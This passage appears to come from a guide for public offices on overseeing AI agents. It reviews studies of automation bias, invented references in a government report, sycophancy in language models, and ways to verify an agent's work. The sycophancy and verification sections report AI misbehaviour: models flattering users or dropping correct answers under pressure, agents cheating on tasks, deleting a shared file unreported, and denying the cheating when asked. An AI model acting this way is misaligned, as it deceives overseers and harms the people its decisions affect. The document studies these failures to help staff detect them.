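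The corrected version disclosed that Deloitte had used a set of tools built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. According to Accounting Times, the department had licensed the tools and hosted them on its own cloud account, and Deloitte had not confirmed whether AI had caused the mistakes. It probably had, because language models readily produce fake references that look real, and a consultant would have little apparent reason to invent a court quotation.

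Someone needed to look up the references, because an invented reference has the same italics and page numbers as a real one. A careful reader could have gone through all 237 pages of Deloitte's report and found nothing wrong, whereas the Victorian report itself contained enough to reveal the mistake. Rudge had the advantage of knowing the field, but anyone could have searched for the papers in a library catalogue and for the quotation in the judgment. Deloitte and the department could both have done this before publication, and each may have assumed that the other had.

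The department maintained that the substance of the review stood and the recommendations had not changed. That may well be true, but the department could only be sure after working out which claims had depended on the missing sources, and by then the report had been public for weeks.

These two cases show that trained professionals can miss obvious mistakes, but not how often they do, because nobody opens an investigation when a manager catches a bad draft and sends it back.

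### Call screeners who overrode wrong scores

An office's ordinary records include the mistakes that staff caught as well as the ones they missed. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) uses such records from the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide whether a report of possible neglect or abuse needs an investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that uses administrative records to predict whether a child will be placed outside the home or become the subject of another call. The worker sees a single score from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk of placement reaches 18, the tool labels the call a "mandatory screen-in", and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to close it without an investigation.

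It later emerged that the tool had been miscalculating some scores. Certain database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so the tool could miss parts of a family's history. Most scores were still right or close to it, but some were far off. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores the tool should have shown and compared them with the scores the workers saw and what the workers did. Their analysis covers 11,802 calls, excluding those the law required the county to investigate.

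The workers did pay attention to the tool. Among calls that deserved the mandatory label when correctly scored, they had investigated 58% before the tool arrived and investigated 71% afterwards. But they did not follow it blindly:

| What the tool showed | Which calls | Share investigated |
|---|---|---|
| "Mandatory screen-in" | All calls with the label | 66% |
| "Mandatory screen-in" | Calls that had the label by mistake | 57% |
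| A score of 11 to 15 | Calls whose correct score was higher | Almost 60% |
| A score of 11 to 15 | Other calls | Around 30% |

The workers were better at spotting risk that the tool had missed than at dismissing risk it had overestimated. Calls that should have had the mandatory label were about equally likely to lead to an investigation whatever score the tool displayed, even when the displayed risk of placement was more than 12 points too low. The investigators' findings suggest that the workers had chosen well. Of the families investigated after a score of 11 to 15, more than half of those whose score was too low went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the others.

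The figures for the mandatory label give a rough score for oversight quality (the share of wrong actions stopped minus the share of right ones blocked). Workers overrode 43% of the mistaken labels and 34% of all labels, so they must have overridden less than 34% of the correct ones. Their score was therefore above 0.09, which is better than chance but probably far below Overseer B's 0.78. The score may also be unfair to them, because overriding a correct label was not always a mistake. The county expected them to weigh the call itself, recent investigations and available resources as well as the risk.

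They could do this because they had details from the call that the tool did not use. They could also open the administrative data system, where a family's child-welfare history was still correct even when the tool had counted it as zero. And they knew how to read those records, because the county had trained them to make these decisions before there was a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues think all of this contributed, but they were analysing past records and could not test each factor separately.

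Few workers may ever have thought that a score was wrong. A worker who sent out an investigator after hearing an alarming call would have corrected the tool's mistake without noticing it. The result for the child is the same either way, but this possibility suggests to an office designing a course that access to the underlying facts may matter more than suspicion of the software.

The tool displayed only the score, with no explanation or list of inputs. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that if it had displayed the inputs, workers might have seen the zeros and discovered the fault, or they might have trusted the neat list and stopped opening the records. Whenever an agent summarises a claim for the caseworker in the benefits office, she too may trust the summary and not open the records.

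De-Arteaga and colleagues also ask whether people hired after the tool arrived would do as well. The records they studied end in December 2017, so the study can't answer this. The question matters for AI agents because once an agent does the routine cases, new staff may never learn to do them by hand.

### Experiments with Dutch civil servants and police officers

Selective adherence means following automated advice mainly when it agrees with what one already believes. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested for selective adherence and automation bias in three experiments in the Netherlands. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) describe their study, *‘Just like I thought’*, as a first experimental test of whether automation bias affects frontline officials.

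Participants read a prediction of how well a teacher would perform, along with evidence that contradicted it. The prediction came from an algorithm for some participants and from a human expert for others. In the first experiment, with 605 participants, the algorithm was no more persuasive than the expert. The second, with 904, found the same and also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, and this tendency did not differ significantly between algorithmic and human predictions.

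The third experiment used the same design with 1,345 civil servants, who showed neither automation bias nor selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran it shortly after a national scandal over childcare benefits, in which the Dutch authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results. The researchers suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. If so, it had the effect that a training course would aim for, although the experiment could not measure how long that effect would last.

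In these experiments, "no automation bias" means only that participants did not trust an algorithm more than an expert. A participant who believed every prediction, whatever its source, would have shown no bias but would still make a poor overseer.

In 2021, Selten and colleagues sent a survey to about 400 Dutch street-level police officers, and 124 completed enough of it to be included. Each officer read up to three scenarios (a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing) and, for each one, chose which of two locations to go to to help seal off the area. A mock AI system, modelled on one that the Dutch police were developing, recommended one of the two. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation matched officers' professional intuition and whether it came with a short explanation. In the robbery scenario, for example, one location was near the highway, where officers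 expect robbers to flee, and the other was not.

The officers rated their trust in each recommendation from 1 to 7. Recommendations that matched their intuition averaged about 5.3. Those that contradicted it averaged 4.7 without an explanation and 5.0 with one. Only the effect of matching their intuition was statistically significant, not that of the explanation.

Selten and colleagues conclude that officers trust only the recommendations that confirm what they already thought. That seems too strong, since the officers' trust in recommendations that didn't confirm their views was still above the midpoint of the scale. The link between trust and behaviour is also fairly weak. Each extra point of trust was associated with about 28% higher odds of following the recommendation, but the margin of error for that increase runs from almost nothing to about 62%. This is only a correlation, because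 the researchers did not assign levels of trust.

Neither location counted as the right answer, so the experiment can show whether officers preferred advice they agreed with, but not whether they were wrong to do so. An officer who has chased many robbers may have good reason to doubt software that directs her away from the highway.

A later experiment also found no clear benefit from explanations. *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) compared how text, visual and combined explanations of a predictive policing system affected retired police officers and members of the public. The combined version made the retired officers trust the system more but did not improve decisions, and none of the versions helped people trust the system appropriately. An office that measured only whether its staff felt better informed could easily have judged the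 combined version a success.

### Overseers and discriminatory advice

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, tested whether professionals correct an AI system that discriminates (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, 2025). The participants were 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, so the study is not directly about public officials. They made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI that either discriminated or had been programmed to be fair. The researchers then interviewed some of the participants and held workshops with them, with experts on fair AI and with policymakers.

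The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one, according to the European Commission, so their oversight did not filter out discriminatory advice. The EU Policy Lab (2024), the part of the research centre that ran the study, had earlier reported that overseers "largely ignored AI advice". Both findings can be true if people mostly ignored the two systems to the same degree. They can't have ignored them completely, because the EU Policy Lab (2025) also reports that the fair AI reduced gender bias in the decisions without eliminating it.

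It would be harsh to blame them for all of this, because discrimination is hard to see in a single case. If a system refuses one woman a loan, the decision may be sound. Any discrimination becomes visible only when somebody compares how the system treats hundreds of similar men and women. Gaube and colleagues describe this kind of systemic oversight, and training people to review individual applications more carefully is a poor substitute for it.

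### Accepting everything and accepting what one expected

The evidence seems to conflict. The manager in Victoria signed off a report that contradicted itself, and a department published references that nobody had looked up. But the call workers overrode a third of the tool's mandatory labels, and the police officers were warier of advice that went against their instincts.

Part of the explanation is that investigators only hear about failures. The tasks also differed. A police officer has an opinion about where robbers go before seeing any software's prediction, and a call worker forms a view while reading the details of a call. Hardly anyone has an opinion about whether a particular book exists. The team manager could have formed a view of the family from the case file, but was reading a finished report with a colleague's name on it. Officials probably accept what they are given unless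 they have a view of their own to judge it against. None of these studies tests that directly.

Judging advice by one's own view is not always a bias. The call workers may have been doing roughly this when they corrected the tool, and it worked because they had good information. Suppose three caseworkers each review 40 of the agent's letters, 20 of which are wrong. Ann approves every letter. Beth and Carol each decide what the claimant owes before reading the letter, and reject any letter that gives a different amount. Beth's decisions are no better than a coin toss, while Carol approves 70% of the correct letters and rejects 70% of the wrong ones.

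| | Ann | Beth | Carol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong letters stopped (of 20) | 0 | 10 | 14 |
| Right letters blocked (of 20) | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| Oversight quality | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |

If a caseworker's own view is right with probability $h$, for right and wrong letters alike, she stops a share $h$ of the wrong ones and a share $1-h$ of the right ones. Her score, $h-(1-h)=2h-1$, depends only on how good her own judgement was to begin with. Carol will also let through every mistake she would have made herself. If she too reads "3/5" as 5 March, the letter demanding two months' money will look fine to her.

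Ann and Beth have the same score but need different training. Ann has to start checking. She needs a routine, such as opening the claimant's message before she approves a letter, and enough time to follow it. She also needs some experience of finding mistakes, so that she believes they are there. A warning that AI is often wrong might help her.

The same warning could make Beth's judgment worse, because she already rejects whatever surprises her and it would give her another reason to do so. If she thinks that claimants who report changes late are usually careless, she will believe a letter that says this claimant waited two months and doubt one that says the claimant reported promptly. Beth needs to learn to look up the evidence when the agent's answer is the one she expected. Knowing the subject better would also help both Beth and Carol, because it raises $h$.

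An office can find out which kind of reviewer it has by planting some errors that match what its caseworkers tend to expect and some that don't. It should also include correct letters of both kinds. Ann will approve every letter. Beth will catch the surprising errors but miss the expected ones, so she would get full marks on a test that contained only surprising errors.

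## Spotting sycophancy: experiments on models and on the people who use them

AI systems tend toward sycophancy, which means saying what the user seems to want to hear at the expense of accuracy. Beth, the caseworker who rejects whatever surprises her, would find little to reject if the benefits agent always told her what she expected to hear. Sycophancy undermines oversight because an official who compares the agent's answer with her own view learns nothing if the agent based its answer on that view.

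### What counts as sycophancy

The simplest form of sycophancy is agreeing with a view the user has stated. For example, a caseworker writes that a claimant is probably hiding savings, and the agent replies that her suspicion is well founded. An agent may also abandon a correct answer when she challenges it. If it correctly reads "3/5" as 3 May and she says she thought it was March, it may apologise and change the date. It may praise weak work, such as by calling a muddled refusal letter clear and thorough. It may also leave out unwelcome facts, which is the hardest form to spot because every sentence in the answer can be true.

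Agreeing with a user is often right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) counts agreement as sycophancy only when the situation calls for correction or at least a qualification. Changing an answer can be right too. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) uses a test that separates "regressive" changes, in which the model abandons a correct answer, from "progressive" ones, in which it abandons a wrong one. So an official can't measure sycophancy just by counting how often the agent agrees with her, because someone also has to know when she was wrong.

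### How training on approval produces it

Developers usually train a chatbot in stages. The model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. It then learns from example requests paired with good answers, a stage called instruction tuning. Next, people compare two answers to the same request and pick the one they prefer. In a common version of this stage, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the developers adjust the chatbot until its answers score well with the second model. The score reflects which answers people prefer but not why they prefer them. If people choose agreeable answers slightly more often than the quality of those answers justifies, agreement raises the score, and many rounds of adjustment make it more common.

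The best-known evidence for this account is *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma and colleagues, 2023). According to Yang and colleagues, it found that sycophancy was widespread in commercial assistants, and that both people and the models trained to predict their choices often preferred well-written sycophantic answers. OpenAI accidentally demonstrated the same mechanism with an update to GPT-4o, then the default model for many ChatGPT users. The company withdrew the update in April 2025 because the model had become excessively sycophantic. *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI blamed a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings for weakening the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check.

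Later work suggests that approval is only part of the cause. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three large collections of human choices between answers. Their figures imply that when one answer was more agreeable, people chose it about 59% of the time in two collections and 52% in the third. Much of this preference was for agreement with true claims.

Yang and colleagues tested three openly documented models after each stage of training. By the end of instruction tuning, each model's sycophancy score was already at least 92% of its score after preference training, which came next. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons. The models were small, and a company that trains heavily on its users' ratings may get a different result, as OpenAI did. Still, a government buyer shouldn't assume that a supplier has solved the problem by leaving thumbs-up ratings out of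 training.

Developers can also cause sycophancy through the instructions they give to an AI that grades answers during training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write grading instructions for admirable values such as supportiveness. The instructions for "social harmony" rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained a small model using instructions that emphasised 20 such values, and using others that emphasised the opposites. Training for the admirable values led to inappropriate agreement in 39.9% of answers, compared with 36.9% for their opposites. The gap is modest, even though the researchers had picked values likely to show one.

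### How sycophantic current models are

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) measured several forms of sycophancy in one recent model, GPT-5.4-mini. They ran it with no special instructions, with instructions to put accuracy before agreement, and with instructions to put agreement first.

| GPT-5.4-mini | Told to put accuracy first | No special instructions | Told to put agreement first |
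|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the user's view on a survey about AI research (50% would be neutral) | 54.8% | 71.7% | 89.5% |
| Has the right answer after repeated challenges | 81.9% | 59.6% | 8.7% |
| Gives warmer feedback if the user says "I really like" the work (ties excluded) | 65.2% | 94.7% | 90.4% |
| Clears both parties when each tells the same dispute as their own | 19.4% | 24.6% | 62.7% |
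| Answers general knowledge questions correctly, with no user opinion given | 53.0% | 54.3% | 53.6% |

The ordinary model already gave praise about as readily as the version told to please. A short instruction reduced most forms of sycophancy without eliminating them, so an office could reasonably include one in its agent's settings. The instruction did not improve the model's general knowledge.

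In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) sent 60 standard requests for advice to 102 models from 17 companies, including the models behind the leading chatbots of September 2026. Every model gave more arguments for what the user was inclined to do than against it, and the imbalance showed no upward or downward trend after 2024.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models and found rates of inappropriate agreement ranging from 0.18% to 47.88%, so an office may gain more by choosing its model carefully than by training its staff. The rate averaged 34% when the user's message signalled that they were closed to disagreement and 14% when they seemed open to it. Putting a short profile of the user just before the question raised the rate by 7 percentage points on average. The profiles were artificial, but an agent that stores notes on each caseworker's habits and opinions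 might have the same weakness.

These percentages aren't comparable across studies. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) points out that researchers have used "sycophancy" to describe anything from accepting false claims to endorsing a user's conduct in a quarrel.

### Whether people notice

People mostly don't notice when a chatbot is sycophantic. Bo and colleagues gave 24 students, all novices in machine learning, two programs to repair, each with four planted errors. Every student used two chatbots, one that endorsed their misconceptions and one that corrected them. With the sycophantic chatbot, they corrected fewer of their false beliefs, followed more bad advice and got worse results. Yet they rated the two equally helpful and reliable, and 71% said they had noticed no difference. The study was small, but the students could compare two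 chatbots, an advantage that a caseworker with one agent lacks.

In a much larger study of personal conflicts, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined being someone whom an online community had judged to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either affirmed or criticised the person's actions. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. Participants rated the affirming replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. According to Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026), they rated sycophantic and non-sycophantic AI as equally objective.

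Part of the reason may be that the models rarely told people outright that they were right. When a user asked about having spent two years pretending to a girlfriend to be unemployed, one model called the conduct "unconventional" and attributed it to a wish to understand the relationship. An official might mistake this for impartial analysis. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that some ChatGPT users say they recognise sycophancy by its flattering words. This works only on the crude kind. Conlon and Schwardmann found that flattery was the weakest predictor of how advice affected people's choices, and the balance of arguments was the strongest. A caseworker would do better to count the reasons on each side than to look for compliments.

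People notice when an AI is less agreeable than usual, and they dislike it. Naveed and Fain had 200 people each discuss policy questions, such as a four-day week, with one version of their model. On a five-point scale, trust averaged 3.73 for the version told to put accuracy first and 4.26 for the ordinary one. The instructions may have changed the model's tone as well as its honesty, so it is unclear which change people disliked. Making the AI more sycophantic than usual did not increase approval, and Conlon and Schwardmann found that people considered a more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful. People seem to like roughly the amount of sycophancy they already get. An office that chose between agents by surveying its staff could easily end up with the less accurate one.

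### What it does to decisions

In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, affirming replies made participants surer of themselves. In the live conversations, people who talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves 25% more in the right than those who talked to the critical one, and were 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. The sycophantic replies were also less likely to mention the point of view of the other person, who in a benefits office would be the claimant.

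A more encouraging result comes from Conlon and Schwardmann, who gave 1,500 people decisions such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger, and asked which way they were leaning. Some then decided alone, while others first talked to an ordinary chatbot or to one instructed to be more sycophantic. The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the person's leaning than one that didn't. Even so, it moved people who leaned in opposite directions 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had predicted that it would move them further apart. The ordinary chatbot also made people slightly more accurate on tasks that had a correct answer. With the more sycophantic chatbot, people barely moved closer together.

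These results are compatible because the experiments made different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues compared an affirming AI with a critical one, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared AI advice with no advice. Slanted advice can still contain useful facts, so it may be better than no advice but worse than honest advice. A caseworker already has the file and the rules, so she would probably benefit less from those facts than the participants did, but the slant would probably be just as harmful.

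### Asking the question both ways

Suppose an official asks the agent to "confirm that this applicant is ineligible". The limit on savings is £16,000 and the applicant has £17,200 in the bank. The agent confirms that he is ineligible and cites the balance. But the file also contains a letter showing that £2,500 of this is a late benefit payment, which the office's rules exclude for a year. Only £14,700 counts, so he qualifies.

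The official could have asked, "Is this applicant eligible? Go through each condition, with the evidence for and against." This neutral question doesn't reveal what she expects, and it asks for the evidence that a sycophantic answer would omit. In *Ask don't tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues report controlled experiments for the UK's AI Security Institute, which found that the phrasing of a user's message affects how sycophantic the answer is. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites evidence that asking a question instead of making an assertion makes a substantial difference.

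She could also reverse the request and ask the agent to confirm that he is eligible. If it confirms that too, she can tell that at least one of its answers is wrong without knowing any savings rules. Naveed and Fain used the same logic when they had each party to a dispute tell the story as their own.

Asking for the strongest case against refusing him has a different purpose, which is to give her something to look up. The agent will produce a case because she asked for one, so the existence of a case doesn't show that the refusal is wrong. If the case mentions the letter about the late payment, she can open the letter. If it offers only general remarks about fairness, she has no new reason to doubt the refusal, though the agent may have missed something.

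| "Confirm he is ineligible" | "Confirm he is eligible" | What the official learns |
|---|---|---|
| Ineligible | Ineligible | The wording did not change the answer, which may still be wrong |
| Eligible | Eligible | The same |
| Ineligible | Eligible | The agent followed the wording, so she must decide from the file |
| Eligible | Ineligible | The agent contradicted her both times, so again she must decide from the file |

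A little probability shows why the original request was a poor one. Say she is 60% sure that he is ineligible. Asked neutrally, the agent says "ineligible" for 90% of ineligible applicants and 10% of eligible ones. That answer would multiply her odds by 9 and make her 93% sure. Now suppose that the leading request makes the agent say "ineligible" for 98% of the ineligible and 70% of the eligible. Her odds become

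$$\frac{0.60}{0.40}\times\frac{0.98}{0.70}=2.1$$

or 68%. The confirmation sounds just as firm, but it has told her very little.

She should put each version to the agent in a new session, because her earlier messages may reveal what she thinks. She should also limit the agent to reading records during the test, or it may send the refusal. Asking "are you sure?" is no substitute for this test. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* cites work by Laban and colleagues in which ten models changed their answers in 46% of cases, on average, when asked only that.

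The reversed question detects dependence on framing, not falsehood. Imagine that the office tries it on 200 applications, and that the agent's first answer is wrong in 22. In 12 of these the wording caused the mistake, and the answer flips. In the other 10 the agent misread a date, and it gives the same wrong answer both times. The answer also flips in 18 cases where it was right at first. If the official treated every flip as an error, her oversight quality would be

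$$\frac{12}{22}-\frac{18}{178}=0.44$$

That is useful for a test that needs no expertise, but it misses nearly half the mistakes. A flip should only prompt her to read the file, so the 18 false alarms add reading time but needn't delay anyone's payment. Some flips won't be sycophancy. For example, when a decision depends on whether a claimant had a "good reason" for reporting a change late, a fair-minded person could argue either side.

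A model that contradicts the user can also be wrong, even when it is defending its work against someone checking it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues count strong objections to a valid claim as a failure too. The version of GPT-5.4-mini that put accuracy first still ended up with wrong answers to 18% of the questions on which the researchers challenged it. An official who has learned to distrust agreement could give disagreement too much credit.

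### Sycophancy in what an agent does

An agent can also be sycophantic in the steps it takes. If the official asks it to confirm that the applicant is ineligible, it might open his bank statement, find £17,200, and draft the refusal without looking at his letters. Every statement in the draft would be true. If she already suspected that he had too much money, selective adherence would make her even less likely to question the draft.

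The experiments described here measured what chatbots wrote, not which records an agent chose to open. The closest evidence comes from Conlon and Schwardmann, who found that all 102 models chose arguments one-sidedly. A model that selects arguments to suit the user probably sometimes selects documents the same way, but this needs testing with agents that have real tools.

The action log would help the official more than a closer reading of the draft, because it shows which records the agent opened. She could give the agent both versions of the request and compare the two logs. If it reads the letters only when she asks it to confirm that he is eligible, the wording of the request is affecting which records it opens. This wouldn't prove sycophancy, since a sensible caseworker may also stop once an applicant fails one condition. Either way, the office can list the records that the agent must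 open before it proposes any refusal.

### Whether people can learn to spot it

There is little evidence that people can learn to spot sycophancy. The most obvious way to teach them is with a warning, but this has not worked well. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a personal conflict with a sycophantic chatbot. Some saw a banner throughout the conversation saying that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The banner slightly lowered their trust in the chatbot and their view of its objectivity, but did not reliably change how right they thought they were or how willing they were to make amends.

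Inattention may be only part of the explanation. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) models a perfectly rational user who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic. This user spirals into false beliefs less often than one who doesn't know, but is still vulnerable, and real people are unlikely to do better.

Teaching people to ask better questions has shown slightly more promise. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) recruited 60 people with an average age of 50 and little experience of chatbots, so they resembled many officials more closely than students do. They ranked items by how useful each would be in an emergency, discussed their ranking with GPT-4o, and then gave a final ranking. They did this twice before training and twice after. All of them watched a video that mentioned sycophancy. Then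 28 learned general tips for writing requests, while 32 learned to leave out their own assumptions and ask for criticism and evidence.

After the second kind of training, the AI was much less likely to give a participant's wrong item exactly the same rank as the participant had. But it repeated the wrong items about as often as before, and participants' final rankings were no more accurate than the other group's. With only 60 participants, the trial could have missed a small improvement. It also can't show whether the first video helped, since both groups saw it.

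None of these studies trained people to tell a sycophantic answer from an honest one and then tested whether they could. An office could do this with closed cases. It would have the agent answer a neutral request about some cases and a leading request about others, then give caseworkers the answers and files and ask which answers left out something important. It should count the honest answers they wrongly suspect as well as the sycophantic ones they catch.

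## Checking an agent's work: experiments and the arithmetic of verification

An agent that isn't sycophantic can still misread a date. Verification means checking an agent's output or report against a source that does not depend on the agent. A caseworker who asks the agent to look again, or rereads its summary, has not verified its work.

### What there is to check

The repayment letter in the benefits office contains several kinds of claim, and she has to check them in different places.

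| Kind of claim | In the repayment letter | Where to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | The daughter moved out on 5 March | The claimant's message, or a call to the claimant |
| Calculation | The amount overpaid since then | The office's own calculator, with the right date entered |
| Reference | The regulation the letter cites | The published regulations |
| Legal basis | The office may recover this overpayment | The regulations, and somebody who knows how they apply |
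| Action | The agent has updated the file | The file |

She should start with the date, because if she redoes the sum with 5 March, she will get the agent's figure and feel reassured for no good reason. References are quick to check but easy to skip, as the invented ones in the Australian welfare review showed. She can look up a regulation to confirm that it exists and contains the quoted words, but she needs to know some benefits law to tell whether it covers this claimant.

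### The agent's report, the action log and the record

Civil servants can look in three places to see what an agent has done. Its report is the message it writes at the end, such as "award recalculated, claimant informed, file updated". The action log lists the steps it took and the result of each. The record is the claimant's file as it now stands.

The agent's report, the log and the file can disagree. If the database was locked when the agent tried to update the file, the agent may still report success, because that is how a job like this normally ends. The log will show an error, and the file will still list the daughter. The log can also be misleading, for instance if it shows a successful update that another program overwrote that night. For anything important, the official should check the file directly.

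The agent's report, the log and the file can also match and still be wrong. If the agent misread "3/5" as 5 March, all three will show 5 March. She can compare them to check whether the agent did what it reported, but she needs the claimant's message to check whether it should have done it.

Agents sometimes report success after cheating. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that rates ranged from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it. Anyone who checked only whether there was more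 space would have thought the agent had done the task properly.

An agent that cheats in most runs and one that hardly ever cheats can both end with the same cheerful message, so an official can't tell from the message which kind she has. Gray Swan's scores are rough. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a margin of error from 1.2% to 7.8%. They also don't predict how often an agent would cheat on benefits claims, which Gray Swan didn't test. The scores are a reason to choose the model carefully and still check its work, since even an agent that never cheats can report a mistake as a success.

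Asking an agent whether it cheated does not help much. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cyber-security tasks, and that all five cheated and most did not admit it when asked. Logs have been more reliable. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 25 cases in which an agent both exceeded its instructions and deceived someone, and 5 in which it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. The agent did not manage to disable monitoring or erase the evidence from its logs in any of these cases, so routine monitoring could have caught them all, provided someone read the logs.

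### What people go by when they check

Checking takes effort, and people look for ways to avoid it. *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a Microsoft review of about 50 papers by Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, concludes that users often treat the fluency, length and speed of an AI's output as signs that it is accurate. These are poor signs, because a language model can write a wrong date as smoothly and quickly as a right one.

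Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments on how far people will follow a fluent wrong answer, reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. They asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a football team's uniform. They chose questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong, and participants could always decline to answer. When nothing was at stake, people without AI got 27.5% of the answers right and people with it got 9.2%, so some participants must have dropped answers they would otherwise have got right. Yet in the experiment that measured confidence, people without AI rated theirs at 30 out of 100 on average, and people with it at 76. In another experiment, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the time, and people with it only 3%.

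Financial incentives helped a little. When participants gained ten cents for a right answer and lost ten for a wrong one, those with AI got 14% to 17% right, compared with 7% to 11% without the incentives. They still did worse than people who had no AI and no money at stake.

This was a harsh test, because a real agent is usually right. Marcoccia and colleagues leave open whether people would be as reluctant to say "I don't know" with a more reliable model. They also didn't record whether anyone looked up the answers, and few people would bother for a ten-cent question about a film. A caseworker has the file in front of her and better reasons to open it. Her equivalent of "I don't know" is to set a letter aside or ask a colleague, and she plausibly does this less often when a finished letter is already on her screen.

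One popular remedy is to have the AI explain itself. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, tested this on 208 people, who saw an AI's verdicts on eight claims taken from fact-checking websites. For each claim, they could use the verdict or ask for more research. Everyone could open the two documents the AI had based each verdict on, and two of the three groups also saw a written explanation. Of the people who got no explanation, 83% opened all the documents, compared with only 55% to 57% of those who got one.

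The explanations made no measurable difference to people's decisions. Participants used 73% of the right verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones. If asking for more research counts as a rejection, their oversight quality was 0.38 overall, and ranged from 0.37 to 0.39 between the groups. The explanations therefore saved some reading without obviously making decisions worse. They could do more harm in the benefits office. An explanation of the repayment letter would clearly give 5 March as the date the daughter left, and the caseworker would have to open the message to see that the claimant had written "3/5".

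Where the evidence appears probably has a large effect on whether people check it. Warren and colleagues cite earlier studies in which only 10% to 28% of people clicked on an AI's links to outside sources. In their own experiment, the documents were in the same window as the verdict, and all but three people opened at least one. An office could easily do the same by showing the claimant's message beside the letter.

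An explanation can also make bad advice more convincing. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* describes an experiment in which 228 experienced evaluators judged entries to an innovation challenge. Adding a written rationale made the AI's recommendations more persuasive but did not make the evaluators' decisions more accurate.

According to Passi and colleagues, some explanations do help because they make checking easier. In one study, people who saw evidence both for and against a claim were about 20% more accurate when a one-sided explanation was wrong. In another, background information from outside the model reduced agreement with wrong answers from 61% to 47%. But people have found such explanations convincing even when they contained contradictions and fabrications, so an office should test them on its own cases first.

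### Arguing with the agent

An official who doubts a letter may ask the agent to justify it. Steven Randazzo, Kate Kellogg and colleagues studied what happened when consultants at Boston Consulting Group did this, as Walsh reports in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*. The consultants used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts from 72 of the consultants.

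When a consultant questioned an answer, GPT-4 gave more statistics to support it. If the consultant persisted, it apologised, flattered them and promised to be transparent, but kept its conclusion. When questioned further, it used a wider range of arguments, including claims about its own credibility. Walsh compares the later stages to a sales pitch.

Stackpole (2026) reports in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* that the study included 244 consultants. The 72 may be only those who tried to check the output, in which case most did not try. The education writer Stephen Downes objects that GPT-4 dates from 2023 and that the business case may have had no correct answer. Both objections are fair, since newer models may respond differently and defending a reasonable recommendation is not a fault. The study is better evidence of how a model can respond to a challenge than of how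 often today's agents respond that way.

It also seems to contradict the finding that models often abandon correct answers when a user asks "are you sure?" Both probably happen, depending on the model, the question and how the user phrases the challenge. If the agent may defend a wrong answer or abandon a correct one, the caseworker can learn very little about the letter from its reaction. Randazzo and colleagues recommend checking facts outside the chat. Opening the claimant's message to check the date would also take her less time than asking the agent twice and reading two long replies.

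### How many cases to check

An official who can't check everything can check a sample. Suppose a share $p$ of the agent's letters are wrong, and she checks $n$ of them, picked at random from a large number. Each has a chance of $1-p$ of being right, so the chance that all of them are right is $(1-p)^n$. Her chance of meeting at least one wrong letter is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If 1% of letters are wrong, a random sample of 50 will include a wrong one only 39% of the time. For a 95% chance, an official needs to check 299.

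She also has to recognise the wrong letter when she reads it. If she recognises a share $r$ of the wrong letters, $p$ becomes $pr$ in the formula. The number of checks she needs for a 95% chance of finding an error is then

$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-pr)}$$

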